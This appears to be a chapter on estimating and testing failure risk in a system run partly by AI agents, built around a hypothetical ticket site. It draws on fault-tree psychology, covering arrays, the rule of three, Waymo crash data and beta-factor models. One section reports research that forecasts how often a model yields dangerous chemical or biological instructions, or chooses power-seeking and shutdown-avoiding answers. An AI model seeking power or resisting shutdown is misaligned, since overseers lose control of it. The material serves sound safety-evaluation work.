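The last two groups were undergraduates, so their lower scores do not mean that bathtubs or incentives make people do worse. Within each experiment, Cronin and colleagues found little sign that a simpler graph, a familiar story or a reason to try harder helped, though some groups were so small that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Of the 32 students who could leave early, about four-fifths had answered each question correctly by the sixth attempt, and the rest did not do so within the hour.

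The most common mistake in the first version was to choose the minute when inflow exceeded outflow by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a total rises and falls with the flow into it.

On the ticket site, the total that matters is the backlog of requests. Suppose the servers can handle 1,000 requests a minute. They receive 1,300 a minute from 9:00 to 9:10, 1,100 from 9:10 to 9:20, and 900 after that. Traffic drops at 9:10, but the backlog grows from 3,000 to 4,000 over the next ten minutes and doesn't clear until 10:00. An engineer who relies on the correlation heuristic would expect the danger to pass at 9:10. The engineer's list would then leave out any hazard that needs a large backlog, such as customers giving up and starting again in a second browser window, during the minutes when it is most likely.

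### Missing branches

A team that overlooks a failure might still protect itself by assuming that its list is incomplete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people do this, using a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full tree had seven branches. Six covered the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism, and the seventh was labelled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start and divided them among the branches.

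Some people saw a pruned tree with three of the six named branches missing. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown by the whole of their share. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | What "other" should have been |
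|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share into "other" with the first pruned tree and 28% with the second, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. This second result is more worrying for a risk projection, because gaps in a list can lower the estimated total as well as distort the shares.

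Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. The figures can be read more favorably, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", two and a half times as much as students who saw the same tree. There were only 29 mechanics, but in a later set of experiments, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject also made smaller errors, though they still allowed too little for what was missing.

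*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested the obvious explanation, forgetting, against two others, credibility and ambiguity. People who trust the tree to include every important cause would reasonably give "other" a small share. They might also remember a cause but file it under a different branch. A corroded wire, for example, could belong to the battery or the ignition, so someone who sees no ignition branch may put it under the battery. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately recorded which causes people thought of and where they put them. They found that forgetting was a broad problem and that ambiguity made it worse, while credibility explained none of the effect.

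This result affects the category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for scenarios nobody has thought of. If the engineers add an "other" line to the ticket company's table, they are likely to give it too small a number. It would be safer to base that number on the company's records, by counting the past outages whose causes were on nobody's list at the time.

The fault-tree experiments measure how much a judgement depends on the drawing, not how far it is from the truth, because the "correct" share for the missing branches came from the people who saw the full tree rather than from garage records. Slovic and colleagues add cases in which expert engineers missed real combinations. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner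 had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. These cases show that the error happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, because Slovic and colleagues picked them as examples of failure.

### Judging the chance of a combination

Suppose now that the engineers have a good list and need a rough idea of how likely each entry is. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. One gamble depended on a single event and the other on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

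- draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (probability 0.50);
- draw red seven times running, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that is 90% red (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48);
- draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

Most people preferred the second bet to the first, and the first to the third, the reverse of the correct order. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a combined probability stay too close to the probabilities of the individual events. People therefore overestimate the chance that all of several events happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

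The second error makes a system with many parts look too safe, because such a system fails if any one of its essential parts fails. Take 200 parts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails that day is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Someone whose estimate of the total risk stays close to one in 1,000 will think the system far safer than it is. The first error doesn't offset this one, because anyone who overestimates the chance that all 200 parts work must also underestimate the chance that at least one fails.

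The same thing happens with a list of combinations. The 30 conditions on the ticket site make 4,060 triples. Suppose each triple had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an outage in a year. An engineer could reasonably dismiss any single triple, but if the triples were independent, together they would have about a 4% chance of causing at least one outage in a year.

Some people seem to average probabilities when they should add them. Carlson and Yates's *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* found that people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, which can't be true. The participants had not misread "or", and their errors fitted averaging. Someone who averages tiny risks will judge the combined risk to be tiny, however many there are.

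Experience with single events does not stop people from overestimating how likely those events are to occur together. When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience of the single events, their estimates for combinations followed the true values more closely from case to case but remained too high overall. A team that writes down its probabilities and combines them properly can avoid the errors Bar-Hillel found. The danger comes earlier, when engineers decide by intuition which combinations are worth calculating.

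### When people overestimate

Overestimating the chance that several events all happen can make a projection too high. On the ticket site, each of the three safeguards misses one bad change in ten, so all three would miss one in 1,000 if their misses were independent. An engineer whose guess stays near one in ten will put the chance far higher than that. By luck, this error would partly offset the opposite mistake of treating safeguards as independent when they miss the same changes.

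A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed 60 people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely various events were. The participants consistently rated two events together as likelier than one of the two. That is impossible too, since two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. Similarly, once somebody has described the night-time change step by step, the team may overestimate how likely that story is.

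The way a list is divided affects how people judge the risks on it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch of their fault tree seemed more important when they drew it as two branches. One explanation is that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share and then adjust too little. If the ticket company's list reads "software, people, network", people would start by giving software a third of the risk. If the list splits software into the agent, the reviewing model and the rollback, they would start by giving it three-fifths. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* replicated experiments from 2003 and, in most scenarios, again found that judgments depended on how the possibilities were divided. The effects were weaker than in the original, and two of the tests gave no consistent support. A team that gives its new AI agent ten lines and its old database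 one may therefore overestimate the agent's share of the risk, even if every line is correct.

People also give too much weight to dramatic events. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various things kill. Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Slovic and colleagues report that tornadoes killed about 99 people a year in a population of 205 million, but participants guessed 564. Strokes killed about 209,000, but participants guessed 7,109. Among causes of similar frequency, the ones participants exaggerated tended to be sensational, and the ones they played down tended to kill one person at a time and to be common in a non-fatal form. Public discussion of an unlikely hazard can also make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of early research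 on recombinant DNA, where scientists raised hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it.

People tend to overestimate how many deaths tornadoes cause and underestimate how many diabetes causes. A team listing what can go wrong at the ticket site can easily make the same mistakes, overrating the risk that an agent deletes every booking and underrating the risk from a slightly unsuitable waiting time.

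These results narrow the claim that people underestimate combined failures. The evidence supports it well for combinations that nobody has written down, and for the total chance that at least one of many unlikely things happens. When someone has described a combination vividly, the evidence suggests that people overestimate its likelihood. Whether a given team's overall figure is too high or too low depends on how much of the real risk its list covers, which can't be determined from experiments with marbles.

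### How far the laboratory evidence reaches

None of these experiments asked anyone to assess an AI system, and most of the participants were students or members of the public who worked alone for minutes or hours on unfamiliar problems. A safety team has weeks to work, with a diagram, incident records and people who know the system. The mechanics' results suggest that some of the errors could be much smaller under those conditions.

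There are reasons to expect these errors to persist in some form. Sterman's players included senior executives, and most of the first group in the department store experiment had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics, yet both groups made the same kinds of mistake as other people. People assessing an AI system also have less experience to draw on. A mechanic may have worked for years on cars that would not start, but nobody has years of experience with a reviewing model that its supplier introduced last month.

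The students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment wrote safety requirements for software, which is closer to the ticket company's task. But the experiment had no group that listed hazards without a method, and it didn't count combined failures separately from single ones. Google's engineers worked on real systems, and the hundreds of scenarios they found with STPA suggest that ordinary reviews had missed a lot. But nobody counted how many of those scenarios a team without a method would have listed.

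A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a system that has had 20 outages and show engineers who don't know what happened a diagram from before the outages. Half the engineers could list hazards unaided and half could use an aid. The researchers could then count how many of the real causes each group named, counting single faults and combinations separately. These two counts would matter much more than the length of the list.

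### Guide words

Guide words are short prompts that an analyst applies to each part or action. Chemical engineers popularized them through the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which uses words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". STPA's four ways an action can be unsafe serve the same purpose. For the action "the server tries again after a failed request", an analyst might ask what happens if the server never tries again, tries more often than intended, or tries again too late, after the customer has given up.

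The fault-tree research gives some reason to expect this to help, because "all other problems" brings little to mind, while "more" and "late" are specific enough to jog the memory. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people with little knowledge of a subject judged by how easily causes came to mind, while people who knew more judged by the causes they recalled. If so, prompts that bring more causes to mind should improve the judgement of those who know the system best.

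In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, the STPA groups wrote a larger share of the requirements than the other groups. But STPA includes a diagram of who controls what as well as prompts, so we can't tell from the result how much the prompts contributed.

A weakness of guide words is that analysts usually apply them to one thing at a time. Five words and 30 conditions make 150 questions, which a team can work through in a few days, but pairing the answers gives more than 10,000 combinations. A practical compromise is to pair only parts that share a resource or sit in the same loop on the diagram. The waiting time, the repeated attempts and the database all sit in one loop, so the team would still examine the night-time change.

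### Imagining that the failure has already happened

In a premortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. The ticket company's engineers might start from the sentence "It is next March, and the site was down for the whole spring sale." They can then look for causes without first asking whether everything will work, a question on which people tend to be too optimistic.

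In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave the "all other problems" category a smaller share. They found the task hard and seemed to take the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. A team that works on its premortem until the ideas run out may therefore end up more confident than it should be. People with good knowledge of the subject relied less on this feeling of difficulty, which is a reason to have them set the share for "all other problems".

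A premortem also encourages people to blame a single cause, which may well be a dramatic one. The organiser can push them towards interacting failures by asking them to explain how the site went down although every part worked as designed. This rules out explanations such as a crashed server or a careless approver. It doesn't make anyone better at following a loop or a growing backlog, so the team still needs to check the explanations with a calculation or a simulation before relying on them.

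### Mixed groups

A group can find more hazards than one person, but only if its members miss different things. Suppose two engineers each spot 60% of the hazards. Together they find 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss the same hazards. The same arithmetic applies to two safeguards.

More people with the same training may therefore add little. Most of the students who got the department store wrong had technical degrees, and a committee of them could easily agree on the same wrong answer. The mechanics did better than the students because they knew cars. For the ticket site, this is a reason to invite the database administrator, the approver and someone from marketing before a fourth software engineer. At Browns Ferry, the useful person to invite would have been someone who knew where the cables ran.

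The right people also need to share what they know. Each team in Sterman's game had someone at every point in the supply chain, but the players could not confer, and only one knew what customers were buying. To avoid this problem, people can write their lists alone, so that the first speaker doesn't steer everyone else, and then go through the diagram together, asking at each arrow what the person at the other end would see.

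### Language models

A language model can write out all 435 pairs and all 4,060 triples of conditions on the ticket site, with a short story for each. People then have to read them. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 36 hours and the triples about 340. Unless the company has a good way to discard the harmless combinations, the bottleneck moves from imagining combinations to judging them, and people will again make errors in judging probabilities.

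Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate roughly 250 loss scenarios, far more than most teams would write by hand, but nobody knows which of them happen. A long list of plausible scenarios shows that the model is productive, but it is little help in estimating how many real hazards are still missing.

The model may also share blind spots with the system under study. Pan and colleagues reported that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If the ticket site's agent, its reviewing model and the company's hazard analyst are all versions of one model, the analysis may miss a danger for the same reason the agent does. Using a different model for the analysis should reduce that risk, although models trained on similar data can still share blind spots.

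Engineers should write their own lists before they see the model's. People who looked at a pruned fault tree barely noticed what was missing, and people who read a neat list of 250 entries are likely to miss its gaps too. The company can then compare the two lists. If each contains many hazards that the other lacks, there are probably many more that are on neither.

The company can test a model in the same way as any other aid, by describing the site as it was before a past outage and checking whether the real cause is on the model's list. It should use outages that it never made public, because the model's training data may include accounts of famous ones, and the model would then be repeating the answer from those accounts.

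## Testing for rare failures and for failures that need several conditions

A list of hazards covers how the ticket site can fail but not how often. The company can estimate the rate of a common failure by counting. If the reviewing model misses 40 of 400 bad changes in a test, its estimated miss rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Counting works much less well for rare failures, because the test may end before one happens.

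### What a clean test shows

Suppose the company sends 1,000 changes through the whole chain of agent, reviewing model, approver and rollback on a copy of the site, and none of them does any harm. If each change has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the changes are independent, the chance of *n* harmless changes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

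(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean changes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.3%. That still allows 30 harmful changes in 10,000, or 15 in a normal year of 5,000.

Such a test can't settle the biggest question about the site, which is whether the three safeguards tend to miss the same changes. The projection was 0.1 harmful changes a year if they miss independently, and ten a year if they all miss the same ones. Ten a year is 0.2% of all changes, and at that rate a test of 1,000 changes would still find no harmful ones about one time in seven. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 a year, or one change in 50,000, would take 150,000 changes with no harmful ones among them, and the agent would need 30 years to propose that many.

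The company can learn more from the same number of tests by planting faults. Only 2% of the agent's changes are bad, so most of the 1,000 tests give the safeguards nothing to catch. If engineers write 1,000 bad changes and the safeguards stop them all, the bound is 0.3% of bad changes, or 0.3 harmful changes a year, which is 50 times tighter than the bound from ordinary tests. This bound holds only if the planted faults resemble the agent's own, and engineers tend to plant faults they can already imagine. The approver also has to review all 1,000 changes, which takes about 14 working weeks at 17 minutes each and four hours a day.

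### Driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US traffic deaths were running at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as the US average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and no developer had then logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release.

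Fleets have since driven those miles with paying passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding millions each week. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and considers its mileage still too low to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

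The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger, because human drivers have them roughly 20 times as often as fatal ones. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small count, the true average could be as high as nine, which would still be 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

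The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. At the study's average rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

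A report on New York found the opposite for serious crashes, putting Waymo's rate at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. That suggests Waymo had about three serious crashes where ride-hail drivers would have had two, a difference that chance easily explains. Professional drivers are still a fair comparison, and harder to beat than the average driver.

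Miles are also the wrong unit for common-cause failures, which affect every car at once, as a faulty software update could. Two thousand cars that receive the same update on the same day count as one trial. The hundreds of millions of miles are therefore weak evidence about these failures, though they are good evidence about ordinary crashes. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, which gives it roughly 2,000 days of experience. Even if no fleet-wide failure had happened in that time, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one about every two years.

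### Testing combinations with covering arrays

So far the tests have taken conditions as they come. A tester can also choose them, and so meet unusual combinations much sooner. The ticket site's 30 conditions have about a billion complete combinations, far too many to test, but each test covers many pairs of conditions at once. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every possible setting of every pair, or of every triple or larger group. For three conditions, four tests cover all the pairs:

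| Test | Sale on | Database slow | Short waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

In a covering array for pairs of yes-or-no conditions, each row is a test, each column is a condition, and any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. With 30 conditions, eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations for every one of the 435 pairs. The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of conditions, but steeply with the number of settings each condition can have and the number of conditions that must be tested in combination.

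The four tests in the table never combine a sale, a slow database and a short waiting time, the combination that brings the site down in the morning. To be sure of testing it, the company needs an array that covers all groups of three conditions. If the outage also depends on the number of repeated attempts and on whether the rollback is still monitoring, the array has to cover groups of five. With 30 yes-or-no conditions, covering all groups of five takes about 500 tests, which is a lot of work but possible on a copy of the site.

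How many conditions need to be tested together depends on how many it takes to trigger real failures. Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST studied this between 1999 and 2004, using records from products such as medical devices, a web browser and a server. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six.

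These records could understate the number of complicated faults. A fault that needs eight conditions seldom appears, and engineers who do encounter it may never identify all eight. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an early NIST summary of six studies, called the data "certainly not conclusive". The best evidence against this doubt comes from studies of systems small enough to test exhaustively. In several of these studies, arrays covering groups of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

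An AI agent may respond differently to the same conditions on different runs, so each test needs to be repeated. If a pair of conditions makes the agent fail only 10% of the time, one run of the right test will probably miss the problem, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Running each of the eight tests 29 times takes 232 runs, which is still manageable.

### Whether a few conditions are enough for machine learning

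A fault in conventional software is often in a particular branch of the code, such as one that runs only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A neural network's mistakes aren't confined to branches like that, so there is less reason to expect a few conditions to explain them.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photo in 20 ways, using five kinds of change such as blur at four strengths. They also altered each question in 20 ways, with typing errors, scanning errors and the like. Combining the two gave 400 joint tests for each of 1,500 questions. The results for two small open-weight models from the Qwen family were:

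| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed unaltered and with every single alteration | 540 | 658 |
| Share of their joint tests that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| Share of these questions that failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Share failing elsewhere among questions that passed all 25 strongest combinations | 14.1% | 11.4% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the photo was slightly blurred and when the question contained mild scanning errors, but answered "brown" when both alterations were combined. It had answered the same question correctly under each alteration alone and under all 25 of the strongest combinations, so a tester who checked only the extremes would have missed the failure.

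Most of these failures are repeatable. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests changed to a failure. The failures also cluster on particular questions. Only 0.51% of the joint tests failed, but 29% of the questions had at least one failure, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have thought the problem negligible. Assuming independence would have greatly overestimated how many questions were vulnerable, because random failures at the same rate would have affected about 87% of them.

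Covering arrays helped only a little here. Wan and Wang compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 joint tests:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

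The array's weak result comes partly from treating the kind and strength of each alteration as separate conditions, four in all. It covers every pair of these. If a tester instead treats "the altered photo" and "the altered question" as two conditions with 20 settings each, every failure involves only two conditions, but covering all the pairs takes all 400 tests. For a neural network, NIST's count of conditions therefore depends on what the tester counts as a condition. Researchers have made quite different choices. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models (2025)* describes one method that covers combinations of objects in a picture and another that covers combinations of regions in a model's internal representation.

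Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *TestifAI*. They measured five models' accuracy on inputs altered in one or two ways at a time, then trained a simpler model on those results to predict accuracy under three or four simultaneous alterations. For three alterations at five strengths each, they ran 91 tests and predicted the results of the other 125. The error in predicted accuracy, averaged over groups of tests, was mostly below 7 percentage points but reached about 11 where all three alterations were severe.

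The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Arif and colleagues predict average accuracy under a combination of conditions, and small tests seem to predict that fairly well. Wan and Wang ask which individual requests will fail, and small tests leave much of that unknown. A company that wants to know how much a slow database and a sale will reduce its agent's overall accuracy can probably extrapolate from tests of pairs. If a single bad change can bring the site down, the company needs to know which individual requests will fail. Both studies used fairly small models, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

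### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can usually measure how close a language model came to failing a test, as well as whether it failed. Even when the model responds safely, there is some probability that it would have produced a dangerous answer to the same prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model.

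The method concentrates on the prompts with the highest probabilities, since much of the risk often comes from those. It converts each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Let ψ(*n*) be the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that for large *n* the scores follow a straight line:

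log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ(*n*) + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log *p* by the same factor.

Suppose the ticket company describes 1,000 situations to its agent and measures the probability that it responds by deleting the bookings. With invented figures, the forecast might look like this:

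| Number of situations | Highest probability to expect | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

The last column falls by a factor of 1.5 at each step. The agent never deleted anything in the test, but at a hundred times the scale the company should expect situations in which deletion is a real possibility.

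Many small probabilities can also add up, even when no single prompt is dangerous. If the agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting the bookings in each of 5,000 situations, the chance that it deletes them at least once is 39%.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some of the others missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The extreme-value method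 therefore tends to overestimate the risk, which is usually safer than underestimating it.

The forecasts also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues used system prompts to give a model ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the model was only choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent on a live system.

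The main limitation is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source and differed only in number. In real use, attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The method can also miss failures that need several conditions. Suppose a combination of conditions occurs in one situation in 50,000 and makes the agent almost certain to fail. A test of 1,000 situations will probably not include it, and the ten highest scores may give no hint of it. Because the method extends the trend in the highest scores, it can't predict failures in a separate group of situations that the test never reached.

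### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually give the average share of tasks an agent completes. For an agent that does the same job every day, the chance that it succeeds on all of *k* attempts, written pass^*k*, is often more useful. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can check eight drafts and keep the best, while pass^8 suits the ticket site, because every failure there affects a customer.

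Two agents with the same average score can have very different values of pass^*k*. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is still 90%. If repeated attempts at the same task are independent, the average score raised to the power *k* is the lowest possible value of pass^*k*, and testers need to repeat each task to find the actual value. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the share of possible sets of *k* runs, drawn from the *n*, that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs, half of the sets of five avoid the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%.

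To interpret the reviewing model's miss rate, the company would also have to show that model the same changes several times. A model that misses one bad change in ten on average might have a 10% chance of missing each one, in which case reviewing every change twice would cut the misses to one in 100. Or it might always miss the same tenth of bad changes, in which case a second review by the same model would add nothing.

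### Why test results may not carry over

All these estimates assume that the test resembles the system in use. The National Academies describe three ways in which the data can differ. The training data may leave out some of the conditions in which the system will work, or they may come from a simulation that differs from reality. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use, which raises the error rate because machine learning achieves a low average error partly by allowing more errors on rare cases. This often happens when a hospital with very different patients adopts a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital.

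The ticket company has the same problem with sales. Suppose only 50 of its 1,000 clean test changes were live during a sale. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3/50, or 6%, for changes during sales, however low the overall bound is. The National Academies recommend checking a system's performance separately in each scenario, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. They also warn that testers have to assume the new situations they use are typical of those still to come, and can't check this before release.

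Updates limit how much evidence a company can collect on each version. If the supplier replaces the reviewing model every three months, each version handles about 1,250 changes, and a perfect record for one version gives an upper bound of 0.24% at best, or 12 harmful changes a year. The company can pool its records across versions, as Waymo does with its software releases, because smaller groups would give less certain results, but the pooled figure describes only the versions that produced it, and a new version could be worse. Wan and Wang's results suggest testing each new model first on the combinations that earlier ones failed.

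A test can also exaggerate the risk. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers who search for the worst possible prompt may find one too unusual to occur in practice, and may miss more ordinary failures because they searched in the wrong place. Finding a failure this way proves that it can happen. To estimate how often it will happen, the company needs to know how often the conditions behind it arise.

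Finally, a part that performs well alone can perform badly in the system. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. It needs a detector for unsuitable conditions, which may itself rely on machine learning and a camera. Fog can make the driving software less reliable and also prevent the detector from noticing the fog. Separate tests of the two parts, each averaged over all weathers, would not reveal how often they fail together. On the ticket site, the reviewing model and the approver could similarly both miss problems in the same changes, such as very long ones. The company could look for such failures by sending the same difficult changes through the whole chain and recording which safeguards miss each one. Where that is too dangerous or too slow, a simulation can supply the conditions, though it may leave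 out some that contribute to failures.

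## Combining probabilities when safeguards can fail together

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives each one, for the sake of argument, a one-in-ten chance of failing in any year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 100 billion. In March 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of them.

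The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out anything that could stop several generators at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a flood high enough to do so comes once in 1,000 years. The flood alone then makes the chance one in 1,000, which is 100 million times higher, and the reliability of each generator hardly matters. Nuclear analysts now allow for shared causes, but they haven't always. In 1966, according to Raju, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, because it expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in 100 years.

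Errors in the individual probabilities usually distort the result much less than wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently. If each of the ticket site's three safeguards independently misses 12% of bad changes instead of 10%, the chance that all three miss one rises from one in 1,000 to one in 579. If each misses 10% but they all miss the same changes, the chance is one in ten.

### The beta-factor model

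The simplest replacement for plain multiplication splits each part's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that defeat every part at once, and the rest strike each part separately. If each of three safeguards misses a bad change with probability *Q*, the chance that all three miss it is approximately

*P* ≈ β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]³.

The first term is the shared failures. The second is the old multiplication, applied to whatever is left. With *Q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1,

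*P* ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or one in 93. The ticket site, with its 100 bad changes a year, should then expect about one harmful change a year instead of one every ten years.

| β | Chance that all three miss a bad change | Harmful changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 508 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 171 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 93 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 33 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

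Even a β of 0.01 doubles the projection. Adding more safeguards of the same kind also can't bring the projection below the shared term. With β at 0.1, a fourth such safeguard improves the figure only from one in 93 to one in 99, whereas it would be one in 10,000 if all four were independent. A crude check that misses half of all bad changes, but shares no causes of failure with the other three, would help more, bringing the figure to one in 186.

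The model assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard. With enough data, analysts can instead use the multiple Greek letter or alpha-factor models, which give separate probabilities for two safeguards failing together, three failing together, and so on.

Eckhardt and Lee proposed a different kind of model in 1985, in which some cases are simply harder than others. Suppose 90% of bad changes are easy and each safeguard misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each safeguard misses 55% of those. Each safeguard still misses one in ten overall. But even if the misses are independent on any given change, the chance that all three miss is

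0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017,

or one in 60. The hard changes account for nearly all of it.

### Where values of beta come from

Engineers estimate β for pumps and generators from operating records. They calculate the share of failures in groups of similar parts in which several parts failed for the same reason. When there are too few records, they use checklists that score how far apart the parts are, how much their designs differ, and whether the same crew maintains them all. For hardware, β is typically between 1% and 10%.

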